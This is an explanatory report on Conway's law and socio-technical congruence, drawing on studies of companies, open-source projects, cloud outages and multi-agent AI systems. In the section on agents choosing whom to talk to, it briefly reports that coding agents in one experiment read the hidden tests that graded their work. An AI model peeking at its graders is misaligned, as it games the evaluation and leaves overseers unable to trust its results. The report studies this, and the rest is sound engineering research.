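| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
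| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In every pair, the tightly knit team's product has the higher cost, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. Changes travel further in StarCalc than in Gnumeric because its direct dependencies form longer chains, even though they are less dense. The number of direct calls therefore doesn't explain the difference in cost.

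Gnumeric is an exception among the open-source products, with a propagation cost at least twice that of any other. One person made almost 40% of the changes to it and four people made about 70%, so it was organized more like a small company team than a large group of volunteers. That fits the hypothesis, although MacCormack and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed, since a tangled program may discourage newcomers.

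The same doubt applies to the whole comparison. As Conway's explanation suggests, developers who share an office may link modules freely because they can easily ask a colleague how something works. But volunteers may also choose to join projects that are already modular, and company managers may care more about speed than modularity. MacCormack and colleagues expect that both mechanisms operate. They compared only five kinds of product, and they matched the pairs by size and purpose without testing that the programs did exactly the same things.

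These results are compatible with the weak support for mirroring in open collaborative projects, because the studies asked different questions. Colfer and Baldwin asked whether the ties inside a project match its dependencies one by one. MacCormack and colleagues asked whether loosely organized groups make loosely connected products, and they can do so even if nobody owns a particular module.

### Which organization would agents copy?

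The boundaries between AI agents might copy the structure of the organization formed by the people who build them, or of the one formed by the agents themselves.

Conway's second step applies to the builders without much change. If the accounts team builds a records agent and the finance team builds a payments agent, the teams have to agree on what the first agent sends and what the second expects. If they rarely talk, they will probably agree on little. But nobody seems to have measured how often company departments determine the boundaries between agents, and most writing on the question so far is commentary.

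The closest thing to data comes from a 2026 report for which Reid and colleagues interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Few organizations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and the researchers had not yet seen one link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. A company with one agent per department is therefore still mostly hypothetical. Employees' separate agents did sometimes interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Where companies chained agents together, a routing agent usually passed the full original context to a specialist agent, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. The interviews covered only some firms in mid-2026, and practice is changing quickly.

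*Arbiter* (2026) applies Conway's law to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a model. It reports that in the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the instructions for managing a to-do list contradict those for committing code, and it suggests that separate teams wrote the two parts. This is a plausible guess based on the prompt's text, but there is no evidence about who wrote each part.

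Some designers copy human organizations on purpose. According to *The Specification Gap* (2026), MetaGPT gives its agents the roles of architect, engineer and tester, and ChatDev simulates a software company. Those jobs divide work that is too much for one person to learn or do. The same divisions may not suit copies of one model that can do all three jobs.

### When agents choose whom to talk to

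The evidence on the agents' own communication is better. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs of coding agents, all using the same Claude model. The agents in a team could message anyone. In one task, each agent received part of the specification for a single function. In the other, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a processing chain.

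The researchers counted two agents as partners if either had sent at least two messages to the other. In teams of four, the average agent had 2.92 partners out of a possible 3 on the shared specification, but only 1.57 on the chain. If the agents in a four-step chain talked only to their immediate neighbours, the average would be 1.5.

Here the task shaped the communication, which fits Thompson's account rather than Conway's. But the experimenters had already divided the task and left every channel open. In many real systems, subagents can report only to an orchestrator, so the designer decides in advance who can talk to whom. Conway's argument should apply there, because two subagents can't settle a question about their interface unless the orchestrator passes it on.

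Naming one agent as coordinator in the prompt had much less effect. No communication hub formed around that agent, and the team was not reliably more successful. Conway's law concerns who actually communicates, so a role assigned on an organization chart or in a prompt need not affect what the team produces.

Communication wasn't always enough, either. In a longer task, the agents had to carry out an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and of four each succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten because the agents didn't agree on whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end, even though they discussed it in every run. The disagreement arose between the seventh and eighth steps, which a single agent owned in the smaller teams but two different agents owned in the teams of eight.

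In these experiments the agents also had access to the hidden tests that graded their work, and many read them. Destefanis and Aste repeated some conditions after blocking that access. The finding about coordinators held, but they did not repeat the comparison of network shapes.

Messages also make up only part of the coordination, because agents can coordinate through shared files. In teams of eight agents, requiring them to do so cut the text they generated by about 42% on the shared specification, since one file can replace many messages. On the chain, where agents already passed their work through files, the same rule increased the text by about 10%. Agents that coordinate through files resemble open-source volunteers more than departments, and a researcher who looked only at their messages might wrongly conclude that they were unconnected.

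### How far the comparison with organizations goes

A working paper from the business school INSEAD, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, makes the strongest claim for the comparison. It starts from problems that organization scientists think any group pursuing a goal must solve, whether its members are people or machines. It then reports that the failures recorded in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems, which an earlier taxonomy had classified, sort "almost perfectly" into those problems.

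That is a useful reason to read the older research, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Categories broad enough to cover every organization would probably fit most failures of any group. Sorting failures into them also can't show that remedies for human organizations will work for agents, and the paper treats the solutions as not yet discovered.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, is more cautious, calling groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". In Liu's simulations and recorded agent runs, arrangements that imitated human organizations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, discussions among agents with correlated errors, or extra checking. Arrangements where agents worked from a durable shared record did better.

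The difference makes sense if mirroring is a way to save human attention, as Colfer and Baldwin argue. An agent can read a long file in seconds and doesn't need to share an office with anyone. Its attention is still limited, since performance declines as context grows, but an engineer can change what it reads or whom it can message by editing a configuration. Conway recommended keeping organizations flexible because the first design is almost never the best one. Reorganizing should be much easier with agents than with departments, though the departments that own the databases will be as hard to reorganize as ever.

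Partial mirroring suggests one such change, letting agents read more widely than they are allowed to act. For instance, the payments agent could read the warehouse's records but not change them. This is an inference from research on companies, and none of the studies above tested it on agents.

Wider read access also conflicts with least privilege, which restricts reading as well as acting. It gives an agent more private data to leak and exposes it to more text that strangers could have written, such as delivery notes. The shop could reduce those risks with a tool that takes an order number and returns only the number of items delivered. That would settle the kettle complaint, but an engineer would build the tool only after realizing that deliveries matter. Firms with broad knowledge can notice dependencies that nobody has listed yet, but an agent that sees only the listed ones is unlikely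 to notice them.

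## What happens when teams do not coordinate across a boundary?

Human teams also miss unlisted dependencies, and some companies keep records detailed enough to measure the damage. James Herbsleb began studying the problem at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker that had spread its software projects over several sites. In *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* (Herbsleb, 2016), he recalls that Lucent had built reliable systems for years and that the technical work had hardly changed. But teams at different sites made incompatible assumptions, and the problems surfaced when they tried to combine their work. They often didn't know who was responsible for what at other sites, and they had almost none of the casual conversation in which people learn things they didn't know they were missing.

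Herbsleb and his colleagues came to treat coordination as a constraint problem. A project consists of decisions, each with a limited set of options, and constraints rule out some combinations. Each decision is made by one person or team, usually knowing only some of the constraints. Suppose one of the refund shop's programmers decides whether the records agent includes sales tax in the amounts it reports, and another decides whether the payments agent adds it. Two of the four combinations produce the correct refund. If neither programmer knows that the decisions are linked, both can choose sensibly and the shop may still refund the tax twice or not at all.

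The theory predicts more failures where people with linked decisions don't coordinate. To test it, researchers need a way to work out who should have coordinated with whom.

### Coordination requirements and congruence

Nobody can list every decision in a large program, so Herbsleb, Marcelo Cataldo and their colleagues treat each file of source code as a bundle of decisions. They build two matrices from a company's records:

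- The task assignment matrix, *TA*, has a row for each developer and a column for each file. Each entry is the number of times that developer changed that file.
- The task dependency matrix, *TD*, has a row and a column for each file. Each entry is the number of times two files changed together in the same piece of work.

They count joint changes because these predicted the need to coordinate better than function calls between files did. The coordination requirements matrix is then

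*CR* = *TA* × *TD* × *TA*ᵀ

where *TA*ᵀ is *TA* with its rows and columns swapped. *CR* has a row and a column for each developer, and each entry measures how much two developers' work depends on each other.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Femi maintain the shop's software, which has one file for intake, one for orders and one for refunds. Their changes so far are:

| *TA* | Intake | Orders | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
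| Dana | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Femi | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The files have changed together as follows, with each file's own total on the diagonal:

| *TD* | Intake | Orders | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Refunds | 1 | 2 | 6 |

For any two developers, the formula multiplies three numbers for every pair of files and adds up the results. The numbers are one developer's changes to one file, the link between the files, and the other developer's changes to the other file. Dana changed the intake file twice, that file changed together with the refunds file once, and Femi changed the refunds file twice, which gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. Eli and Femi get 27, because both changed the orders file (3 × 5 × 1 = 15) and Eli's orders file is linked to Femi's refunds file (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). Dana and Eli get 0, because the intake and orders files have never changed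 together.

| *CR* | Dana | Eli | Femi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Eli | 0 | 45 | 27 |
| Femi | 4 | 27 | 37 |

Another matrix, *CA*, records which pairs of developers actually coordinated. Congruence is the share of the nonzero entries in *CR* that are also nonzero in *CA*. Two pairs here need to coordinate, leaving out the diagonal, which compares each person with themselves. If Eli and Femi talk but Dana and Femi don't, congruence is 1/2. Daily conversations between Dana and Eli would not raise it, because that pair doesn't need to coordinate.

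This basic measure treats the 4 and the 27 alike, though other researchers have proposed weighted versions. A more serious limitation is that *TD* contains only dependencies that have already led to joint changes, so the shop could have perfect congruence and still miss the link between refunds and deliveries.

### Two large projects

In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) applied the method to projects at two companies where each architectural component belonged to a single team.

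| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Data storage system | Embedded software for cars |
| Period | 39 months | 65 months |
| Developers | 114 in 8 teams | 380 in 37 teams |
| Locations | 3 in North America | 8 in Europe and India |
| Source files | 7,737 | 9,074 |
| Components | 27 | 562 |

The researchers measured coordination in several ways. Structural congruence counts two developers as coordinated if they belong to the same team, and geographical congruence does so if they work at the same location. Both measures show only that the developers could easily have talked. For project A, the researchers also had evidence of actual exchanges from comments on work items and chat logs.

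The researchers counted a file as having failed if developers had to change it to fix a field defect. In project A, this meant a defect reported after release. Defects after release were rare in project B, where they could mean recalling vehicles, so the researchers used defects found during integration and system testing. They controlled for other likely causes, including file size, the amount of code changed and the number of dependencies.

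Files with higher structural congruence failed less often in both projects. In project A, moving from the lowest observed value (0.156) to the highest (0.421) reduced a file's estimated probability of failure by 18.6%. In project B, moving from 0.009 to 0.891 reduced it by 7.6%. Geographical congruence had a significant effect only in project B. In project A, coordination through chat and work-item comments was also associated with fewer failures.

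These effects are modest. How tightly a file's dependencies clustered mattered much more, with reductions of 71.6% and 90.4% across the observed range. But even the best-placed file in project A had less than half its coordination requirements inside one team, which shows how poorly the team boundaries fitted the work.

Cataldo and Herbsleb measured productivity by how many days developers took to finish a piece of work. Higher congruence went with shorter times in both projects. Each type of congruence had a small effect, but together they were the second most important factor in project A and the third in project B, behind various kinds of experience.

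Neither result proves that better coordination would have prevented the failures, because the researchers observed existing teams rather than assigning some to coordinate more. An awkward task may both involve several teams and lead to more failures, and the controls may not fully capture how awkward the task was.

*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found no meaningful relationship between developers' communication and software quality in 25 open-source projects, including Spark and Cassandra. The study measured congruence, which is how often developers who worked on the same file or on related files also communicated through mailing lists or issue trackers. It compared congruence with bugs and with churn, the amount of code that developers rewrote. It also compared congruence in one period with quality in the next and found no delayed effects.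 The estimated influence of congruence rarely exceeded 10% of the combined influence of all the factors in the model, and it was harmful nearly as often as it was helpful.

The results may differ because of the kind of project studied, since open-source developers often coordinate through the shared code instead of talking. The studies also measured coordination differently. One counts two colleagues on the same company team as coordinated even if they never wrote to each other. Still, Mauerer and colleagues studied far more projects than Cataldo and Herbsleb did, and their result makes it hard to treat congruence as a general cause of good software.

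### The assumption of independence

Companies divide a system into modules partly so that teams won't have to talk much. Architects first settle the decisions that affect several modules, and each team then works within them. Cataldo and Herbsleb argue that this leads teams to assume they are more independent than they are, and that more problems appear when they integrate their work. They cite earlier field research for this, including *How a Good Software Practice Thwarts Collaboration* (de Souza, Redmiles and colleagues, 2004).

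Application programming interfaces, or APIs, specify how one piece of software can call another. Souza and Redmiles (2009), in *On The Roles of APIs*, observed two software teams and found that an API served as a contract, a boundary and a means of communication. As a contract, it let developers work in parallel. It also gave them something specific to discuss, and the boundary it marked between them established what they should discuss.

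This could hide a problem. Suppose the shop's accounts and finance teams agree that the records agent will send a list of charges, each with a date and an amount. They might spend an hour on the date format but never ask whether two equal charges could be two purchases, because the specification gives them no reason to. Once both agents handle the list correctly, each team may think its work is done.

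Dependencies also change after the architects have drawn the boundaries. In project A, the average developer had 27.2 coordination requirements a month, of which 2.9 were new. In project B, 5.3 out of 25.8 were new. The share varied widely, and in some months more than 30% were new. Many of the new requirements crossed team lines, often between people whose work had not been interdependent for months.

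Structural congruence fell over time in both projects. The teams' boundaries stayed roughly the same while the software developed links across them. In project A, the 18 developers who made half of all the changes compensated by learning to coordinate well through chat and work-item comments. Most of their colleagues used the same tools but never achieved high congruence through them, apparently because they weren't talking to the right people.

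### Missed interfaces in an aircraft engine

The matrices above infer dependencies from past changes, but in engineering, experts can sometimes list them directly. *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) uses such a list for the PW4098, a large aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney. A separate team designed each of the engine's 54 components, and the company grouped the teams to match the engine's eight systems, so the organization closely mirrored the product.

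The researchers asked design experts which components depended on which others, for example because one transferred heat or vibration to another. The experts identified 569 of these dependencies, or interfaces. The researchers then asked the teams designing the components whom they had gone to for technical information. For 220 of the interfaces (39%), the team whose component depended on another had not gone to the team designing that other component.

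| | Interfaces | No direct communication |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 319 | 150 (47%) |
| Strong | 250 | 70 (28%) |
| All | 569 | 220 (39%) |

Teams missed a larger share of the interfaces between systems than of those within a system, and 52% of the interfaces between systems had no matching communication. Teams generally paid more attention to strong interfaces, but Sosa and colleagues found no evidence that this helped more at the boundaries, where it was most needed. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had perceived many strong interfaces across boundaries as weak and so had not planned for them.

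Teams that didn't talk about a shared interface were not always making a mistake. Within a group, a team could often learn what it needed from a third team that had spoken to both sides. Some of the 220 interfaces may also have received attention from six integration teams that Sosa and colleagues left out, whose job was to make the whole engine work and who talked to almost everyone. Teams missed a larger share of the interfaces between systems than within them, but the statistical analysis suggests that they did better between systems than expected, given how strongly both interfaces and communication clustered within groups.

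A missed weak interface typically reduced performance or durability slightly, although even that can become expensive over the 25 to 30 years an engine is in use. Two missed strong interfaces, both between different systems, caused major setbacks. One put excessive loads on parts during early tests, and the company had to redesign the parts and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and it cost much more to fix because nobody discovered it until the first engines were in service.

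Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent this sort of problem by requiring teams to regularly update a document that set out each component's requirements. In two cases, teams followed the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. According to Sosa and colleagues, if the teams had met, they would have discovered loads passing between their components that weren't in the document.

The survey also found 74 cases of the opposite kind, in which teams communicated even though the experts had listed no interface between their components. One of the turbine teams realized that a planned test of the fan would send high loads through the whole engine and arranged to meet a fan team. At least 25 of the 74 cases were between different systems, and many of those 25 involved real interfaces that the experts had missed. A manager who cut every conversation that the design didn't require would have prevented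 these discoveries. Congruence also leaves them out, because it counts only the requirements already in the matrix.

### Organizational distance and physical distance

A larger study tested whether organizational boundaries are associated with failures in Microsoft's Windows Vista. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined 3,404 binaries, the program and library files that make up the operating system, built from more than 50 million lines of code. They tried to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release.

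They used eight measures of the organization behind each binary. These included how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had since left the company, how many times it had been edited, and how many parts of the company had made at least 10% of the edits. Another was the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. If that manager was near the bottom of the hierarchy, a small group owned the binary, but if only a senior executive qualified, responsibility was spread widely.

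The table compares this model with others that used more conventional measures. Precision is the share of the binaries a model flagged that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of the failure-prone binaries that it flagged.

| Measures used | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Eight organizational measures | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Churn | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Dependencies | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Complexity of the code | 66.0% | 79.3% |
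| Bugs found before release | 62.9% | 73.8% |
| Test coverage | 54.4% | 83.8% |

The organizational model did best on both measures. It did about as well when the researchers repeatedly built it on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, averaging 87% precision and 84% recall.

However, the organizational measures could predict failures without causing them. An important binary may attract engineers from many departments and also be more likely to fail, regardless of how the company is organized. The organizational and code churn models both include the number of edits, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the organization from that of the code. The researchers also didn't measure communication, so while the results are consistent with the view that spreading work across departments causes coordination failures, they don't show that those failures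 occurred.

Bird and colleagues (2009) studied the same product in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* and found that physical distance had little effect on failures. They classified each binary by the smallest area, from a single building up to the whole world, that accounted for at least 75% of the changes to it. In one comparison, binaries developed across distant sites had 9.2% more failures on average than those developed close together. After they controlled for the number of developers, most of the differences became negligible. In the comparison with single-building binaries, the differences that remained significant were at most 6%.

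The distributed binaries were about as complex as the others, changed about as much and had similar dependencies, so managers had not simply given distant teams the easy work.

Organizational distance could predict failures even though physical distance did not, because the two are different. Microsoft's engineers in Redmond and Hyderabad often had the same direct manager, used the same tools and worked to a common schedule. They held regular calls, with the two sites taking turns to stay late. Experienced employees who had moved from Redmond to India early in the project served as go-betweens. Two engineers in the same building, however, could belong to different departments. Bird and colleagues compared the eight organizational measures with how widely each binary's developers were scattered and found only weak correlations.

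They conclude that a project with a compact organization and scattered offices would do better than the reverse. That seems likely for Vista, but no causal test supports it, and an outsourced project without Microsoft's shared tools and managers could turn out differently. At Lucent, work that involved more than one site took about two and a half times as long as work at a single site.

The Lucent result also shows why controlling for the number of developers can mislead. Herbsleb found that distance had no direct effect on delay there. Work across sites took longer because it involved more people. Those extra people were possibly involved because managers didn't know whom to ask and had to reassign the work. If distance brings more people into a task, a model that holds their number constant will hide part of the harm. This makes little practical difference for Vista, where the gap was small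 even before the adjustment.

Both Vista studies suggest that the number of people matters. Nagappan and colleagues cite Fred Brooks's observation that *n* engineers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a binary with 32 engineers has 496. Bird and colleagues' model explained between 2% and 4% of the variation in failures before they added the number of developers, and 33% after.

### What carries over to agents

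Many of the obstacles in these studies don't apply to AI agents. Agents don't work in different time zones or take national holidays, and they don't hesitate to contact a stranger in another department. If the system allows it, one agent can question another within seconds. Each message takes up some of the recipient's context, but that is usually a much smaller burden than a meeting between two engineering teams.

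Congruence might be easier to measure for agents. Cataldo and Herbsleb had no records of phone calls or emails, but an engineer can log every message between agents and every record they read or change. The engineer could then use the same formula to find agents that handle linked data without communicating, but would still miss any link that has never appeared in the logs.

Making messages easy to send also doesn't help an agent that sees no reason to send one. Reid and colleagues point out that if one agent has a tool that another needs, at least one of them has to realize that they should coordinate. This requires some idea of what the other agent knows and is trying to do. They warn that a language model's understanding of its peers may change between interactions, because the model works it out again each time from its stored memories and latest observations. Sharing files doesn't solve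 the problem either. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), agents working on the same file silently overwrote each other's changes.

People can discover a missing dependency in other ways. Some of the engine designers looked for new interfaces because they remembered problems with earlier engines, and Lucent's engineers learned a lot from colleagues when they could meet in person. An agent that starts each task with only its instructions and a short summary has no such experience unless its designers give it a memory of past work.

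Designers can also write the dependencies into the instructions. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) ran coding agents on plans that left out some of the data dependencies between tasks. On the easiest task, later agents repaired the damage themselves, but that task's detailed instructions already contained all the dependencies that mattered. Such instructions can cover only what their writer knows about. Pratt & Whitney's requirements document had the same limitation and omitted the loads that later caused trouble.

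## When software was split into separate services, did failures fall or move?

Many companies have already divided their software in much the way developers now divide work among agents. They used to run one large program, called a monolith, and now run dozens of smaller ones, called services or microservices. Each service has its own job and often its own data, and sends requests to the others over a network. Outages are expensive, so engineers usually investigate them and record what went wrong. These records offer some evidence on whether dividing a system reduces its failures or moves them to the places where the parts meet.

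Xu and Sun argue in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that individual systems are becoming simpler and easier to test, while the interactions between them are becoming more complex and error-prone. If both claims are right, the total number of failures could rise or fall.

### Failures without a faulty part

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) defines a cross-system interaction failure as one caused by a discrepancy between systems that each work correctly by their own specifications, so an engineer who examined either system alone would find no bug. The paper calls the system that makes a request "upstream" and the one that responds "downstream".

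In a dependency failure, by contrast, the downstream system breaks down by itself and the upstream system can't handle the failure. For example, the refund shop's order database might crash, leaving the records agent unable to answer. It would be an interaction failure if the database were running normally but returned amounts in cents and the agent read them as dollars, turning a $60 charge into $6,000.

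Engineers can test for a dependency failure by switching off the database, but to test for the mix-up over cents, they would have to create that particular misunderstanding. The usual protections don't help much either. A backup database would keep the shop running after a crash, but it would return the same amounts in cents. Tang and colleagues found that the systems they studied had extensive protection of this kind for their own parts but almost none for their interactions with each other.

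### A zero with two meanings

On December 14, 2020, many of Google's services stopped working because Google could not verify who its users were. Bergen and Grant (2020), in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*, reported that Gmail was among the major services affected. The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to IT World Canada.

The trouble had begun in October, when engineers registered the User ID Service, which keeps an identifier for every account, with a new system for allocating computing resources. They left parts of the old system in place, and these reported that the service was using no resources. Google said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that a grace period delayed the consequences. When it expired, the automated quota system cut the service's allowance. Google had safety checks to prevent many unintended cuts, but they did not cover a reported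 load of zero for a single service.

Tang and colleagues classify this as an interaction failure. The zero came from a monitor that was no longer registered, but the quota system used it as the expected load. Google said in its statement that the old components reported the usage incorrectly, which sounds more like an ordinary bug. Which description is better depends on what a disconnected monitor was supposed to report, which possibly nobody had ever specified.

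Automated quotas also played a part in a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. According to Google's initial analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, an invalid quota update spread worldwide and caused its systems to reject customers' requests. Most regions recovered within two hours, but in one the quota database became overloaded and recovery took much longer. The invalid update may have been a simple fault in one system, so the outage is not clearly an interaction failure.

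### Requests that outran the replies

Another case in Tang and colleagues' study involves Flink, a program that processes streams of data, and YARN, which shares out the capacity of a group of computers. Flink requests "containers", which are reserved portions of a machine. It counts the containers it still needs and lowers the count when YARN reports allocating some.

Flink repeated its request for containers every 500 milliseconds. YARN replied in time when Flink needed only a few containers, but took longer when Flink needed many. Flink then requested everything still on its list again, plus anything new, and YARN treated the repeats as additional requests. If the list grew from one container to two and then three, YARN would receive six requests for three containers. In the reported case, YARN received more than 4,000 requests and became overloaded.

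A program can reasonably repeat an unanswered request, and another can reasonably fulfill each request it receives. The problem was that Flink's developers had written their code as if YARN would always finish within half a second. In May 2019 they made the interval adjustable, and in early November they reduced the number of surplus requests. Later that month they rewrote the code so that Flink no longer needed a prompt reply.

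The refund shop could have the same problem. If the payments agent is slow and the intake agent sends its request again, the customer might get two refunds. Giving each refund its own number, and using the same number when the request is repeated, would prevent this if the payments agent's software checks the number.

### How common are interaction failures?

Tang and colleagues examined public reports of 55 cloud outages (20 at Google, 20 at Microsoft Azure and 15 at Amazon) and judged that interaction failures caused 11 of the outages (20%). Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 also disrupted outside services. Cloud companies typically publish reports only on their most severe incidents and say little about the causes, so the 20% is a rough estimate for major outages and may not hold for smaller ones.

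To study the causes in more detail, the researchers examined seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Flink and YARN. They searched the developers' records for serious problems whose title or summary named at least two of the systems. From 1,428 results they took a random sample of 360, which contained 120 interaction failures and 26 dependency failures. The rest did not involve a failure between systems. Because the search looked for problems that mentioned several systems, it can't show what share of all failures occur between systems.

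| Type of interaction | Failures | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as tables and files | 61 (51%) | 50 involved metadata |
| Management, meaning configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | 30 involved configuration |
| Control, such as scheduling and allocating resources | 20 (17%) | 13 involved misuse of the other system's interface |

One failure involved metadata, which is information about data, such as a file's name and size or the type of value in each column of a table. Spark, a data-processing program, checked that the size of every file was zero or more, but HDFS, a storage system, gave compressed files a size of −1. Spark's jobs failed whenever they reached a compressed file.

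More than half of the data failures (35 of 61) involved tables, while none involved name-value pairs. Tang and colleagues conclude that complex data is more prone to these failures. That is plausible, since a table has more details that two systems can interpret differently. But only one of the 15 combinations of systems studied used a store built on name-value pairs, so the lack of failures may be partly because the systems rarely exchanged data in that form.

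In 18 of the 30 configuration failures, a setting that should have governed the interaction had no effect, because the software either ignored it (12 cases) or replaced it with another value (6 cases). For example, Spark's connection to Hive, a database system, ignored the settings for Kerberos, which verifies the identity of users and programs. This kind of failure is hard to find by inspecting the settings, because the settings are correct. If the refund shop lowered its limit from $200 to $100 in a central file but the payment software kept using an older copy, an engineer who checked the central file would see nothing wrong.

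Of the 120 failures, 89 made a program or job crash, so they were easy to notice. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that silent failures are less likely to reach the developers' records, so the true share of crashes is probably lower.

It may be lower still among AI agents. An ordinary program that expects a number and receives a word will often stop. A language model will usually interpret the word somehow and carry on. When the shop refunded the customer who had bought two kettles, no agent reported an error.

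### Repairs that leave the mismatch in place

Developers changed the code to fix 115 of the 120 failures. In 46 of those cases (40%), they only added a check or improved error handling, without changing the interaction. For example, Spark's developers changed their check to accept a file size of −1. That solved the problem for Spark, but HDFS still used that size to signal that a file was compressed, so any other program that read the file could have the same problem.

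In all but one case, the upstream system's developers fixed the mismatch. They had the stronger incentive, and changing the downstream system could have broken other programs that relied on its behaviour. Each upstream team may therefore have to find and fix the same mismatch separately.

The repairs were concentrated in a small amount of code. Many systems keep the code for communicating with each other system in a separate module called a connector. Connectors made up less than 5% of the code but accounted for 68 of the 115 repairs, partly because the study covered only interaction failures, which tend to involve the code that handles interactions. Connectors are still a good place for engineers to look for faults, and developers' own tests seldom cover this code thoroughly. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that components work together, involved any of the other systems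 Spark depends on.

Fixing reported failures also didn't bring Spark and Hive fully into agreement. They had more recorded failures between them than any other pair of systems, and had received many fixes, but Tang and colleagues still found 15 new discrepancies when they tested the two together.

### A spacecraft lost over units

Tang and colleagues cite the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 as a classic interaction failure. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and monitored it from Denver, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California navigated it. Small thruster firings slightly altered the spacecraft's course, and the navigators relied on data from a ground program called Small Forces to account for them.

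According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-seconds, but the navigators read the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-second equals 4.45 newton-seconds, so their model understated the effect of each firing by that factor.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight on the spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array kept building up momentum that the thrusters had to remove. The errors accumulated for nine months. The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. In the final week their estimates dropped to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival they calculated that it could be as low as 110. The true figure was about 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft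 could not survive below 80.

This case doesn't strictly fit Tang and colleagues' definition, because one part broke its specification. The interface specification required metric units and, unlike Pratt & Whitney's requirements document, was correct. NASA (2009) reported that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, and that investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing of the software.

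There were also warnings during the flight. Different methods of calculating the spacecraft's path gave different results, and one consistently showed it passing closer to Mars. The navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft and reported some of the discrepancies only informally. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about them on September 27, four days after losing contact, and the error in units was found two days later.

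NASA's investigators listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication between parts of the project and inadequate staffing and training. In an early statement carried by SpaceNews, the agency said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of its checks to detect it. Some mismatches are inevitable when a project is divided, and the harm they do depends partly on whether anyone follows up on signs of them.

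### Interface faults inside one program

Engineers counted interface faults long before companies split their software into services. Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist studied a large real-time system, one that must respond within strict time limits, in a 1985 paper and in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987). They classified 68% of its faults as interface faults. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone had earlier found that interface faults were the largest class in a medium-sized system, at 39%.

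Perry and Stieg (1992) review both results in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* and add their own survey at AT&T. All three studies define an interface fault as one associated with structures that a module uses but that lie outside it. This definition is much broader than Tang and colleagues' because it includes plain mistakes, such as using another module's function incorrectly.

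Perry and Stieg surveyed the people who had dealt with the faults found while testing one release of the AT&T system, which had at least a million lines of code. By their rough classification, 49% of the design and coding faults were interface faults, and these took 56% of the repair effort. Unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system were especially slow to fix, with 38% taking more than five days, compared with 14% of faults in a module's own functions.

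The causes also differed. About 80% of the faults caused by missing or incomplete requirements were interface faults, while slightly more than half of those caused by ambiguous requirements were inside a module. The comparison rests on small numbers, since these two causes together accounted for only about 7% of the faults. But it makes sense that omissions would cause more trouble at interfaces. Programmers who miss something about their own module may notice while working on it, but they may never encounter a missing fact about someone else's.

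The survey has weaknesses. About a third of the recipients did not reply, some answered up to nine months after fixing the fault, and management did not allow the researchers to verify the answers.

Even so, in the older studies, interfaces between modules were already a major source of faults in the 1980s, in large programs that ran as one system. When a company turns a module into a service, some of the failures at its new boundary may be ones that used to occur inside the program, rather than ones the split created. A single agent with ten tools also has interfaces, because each tool has its own rules about what to send it and what its results mean.

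### A company that split its software

Separate services have interface problems too. *A Taxonomy of Integration-Relevant Faults for Microservice Testing* (Gregor, Hentschel and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 10 software professionals and a survey of another 16. All 16 survey respondents had encountered a service with the wrong configuration, and 94% had encountered incompatible components, such as one service sending an amount in dollars that another reads as euros. Many participants were the researchers' own contacts, and the study did not compare microservices with monoliths, so it can't show whether splitting software made these faults more common.

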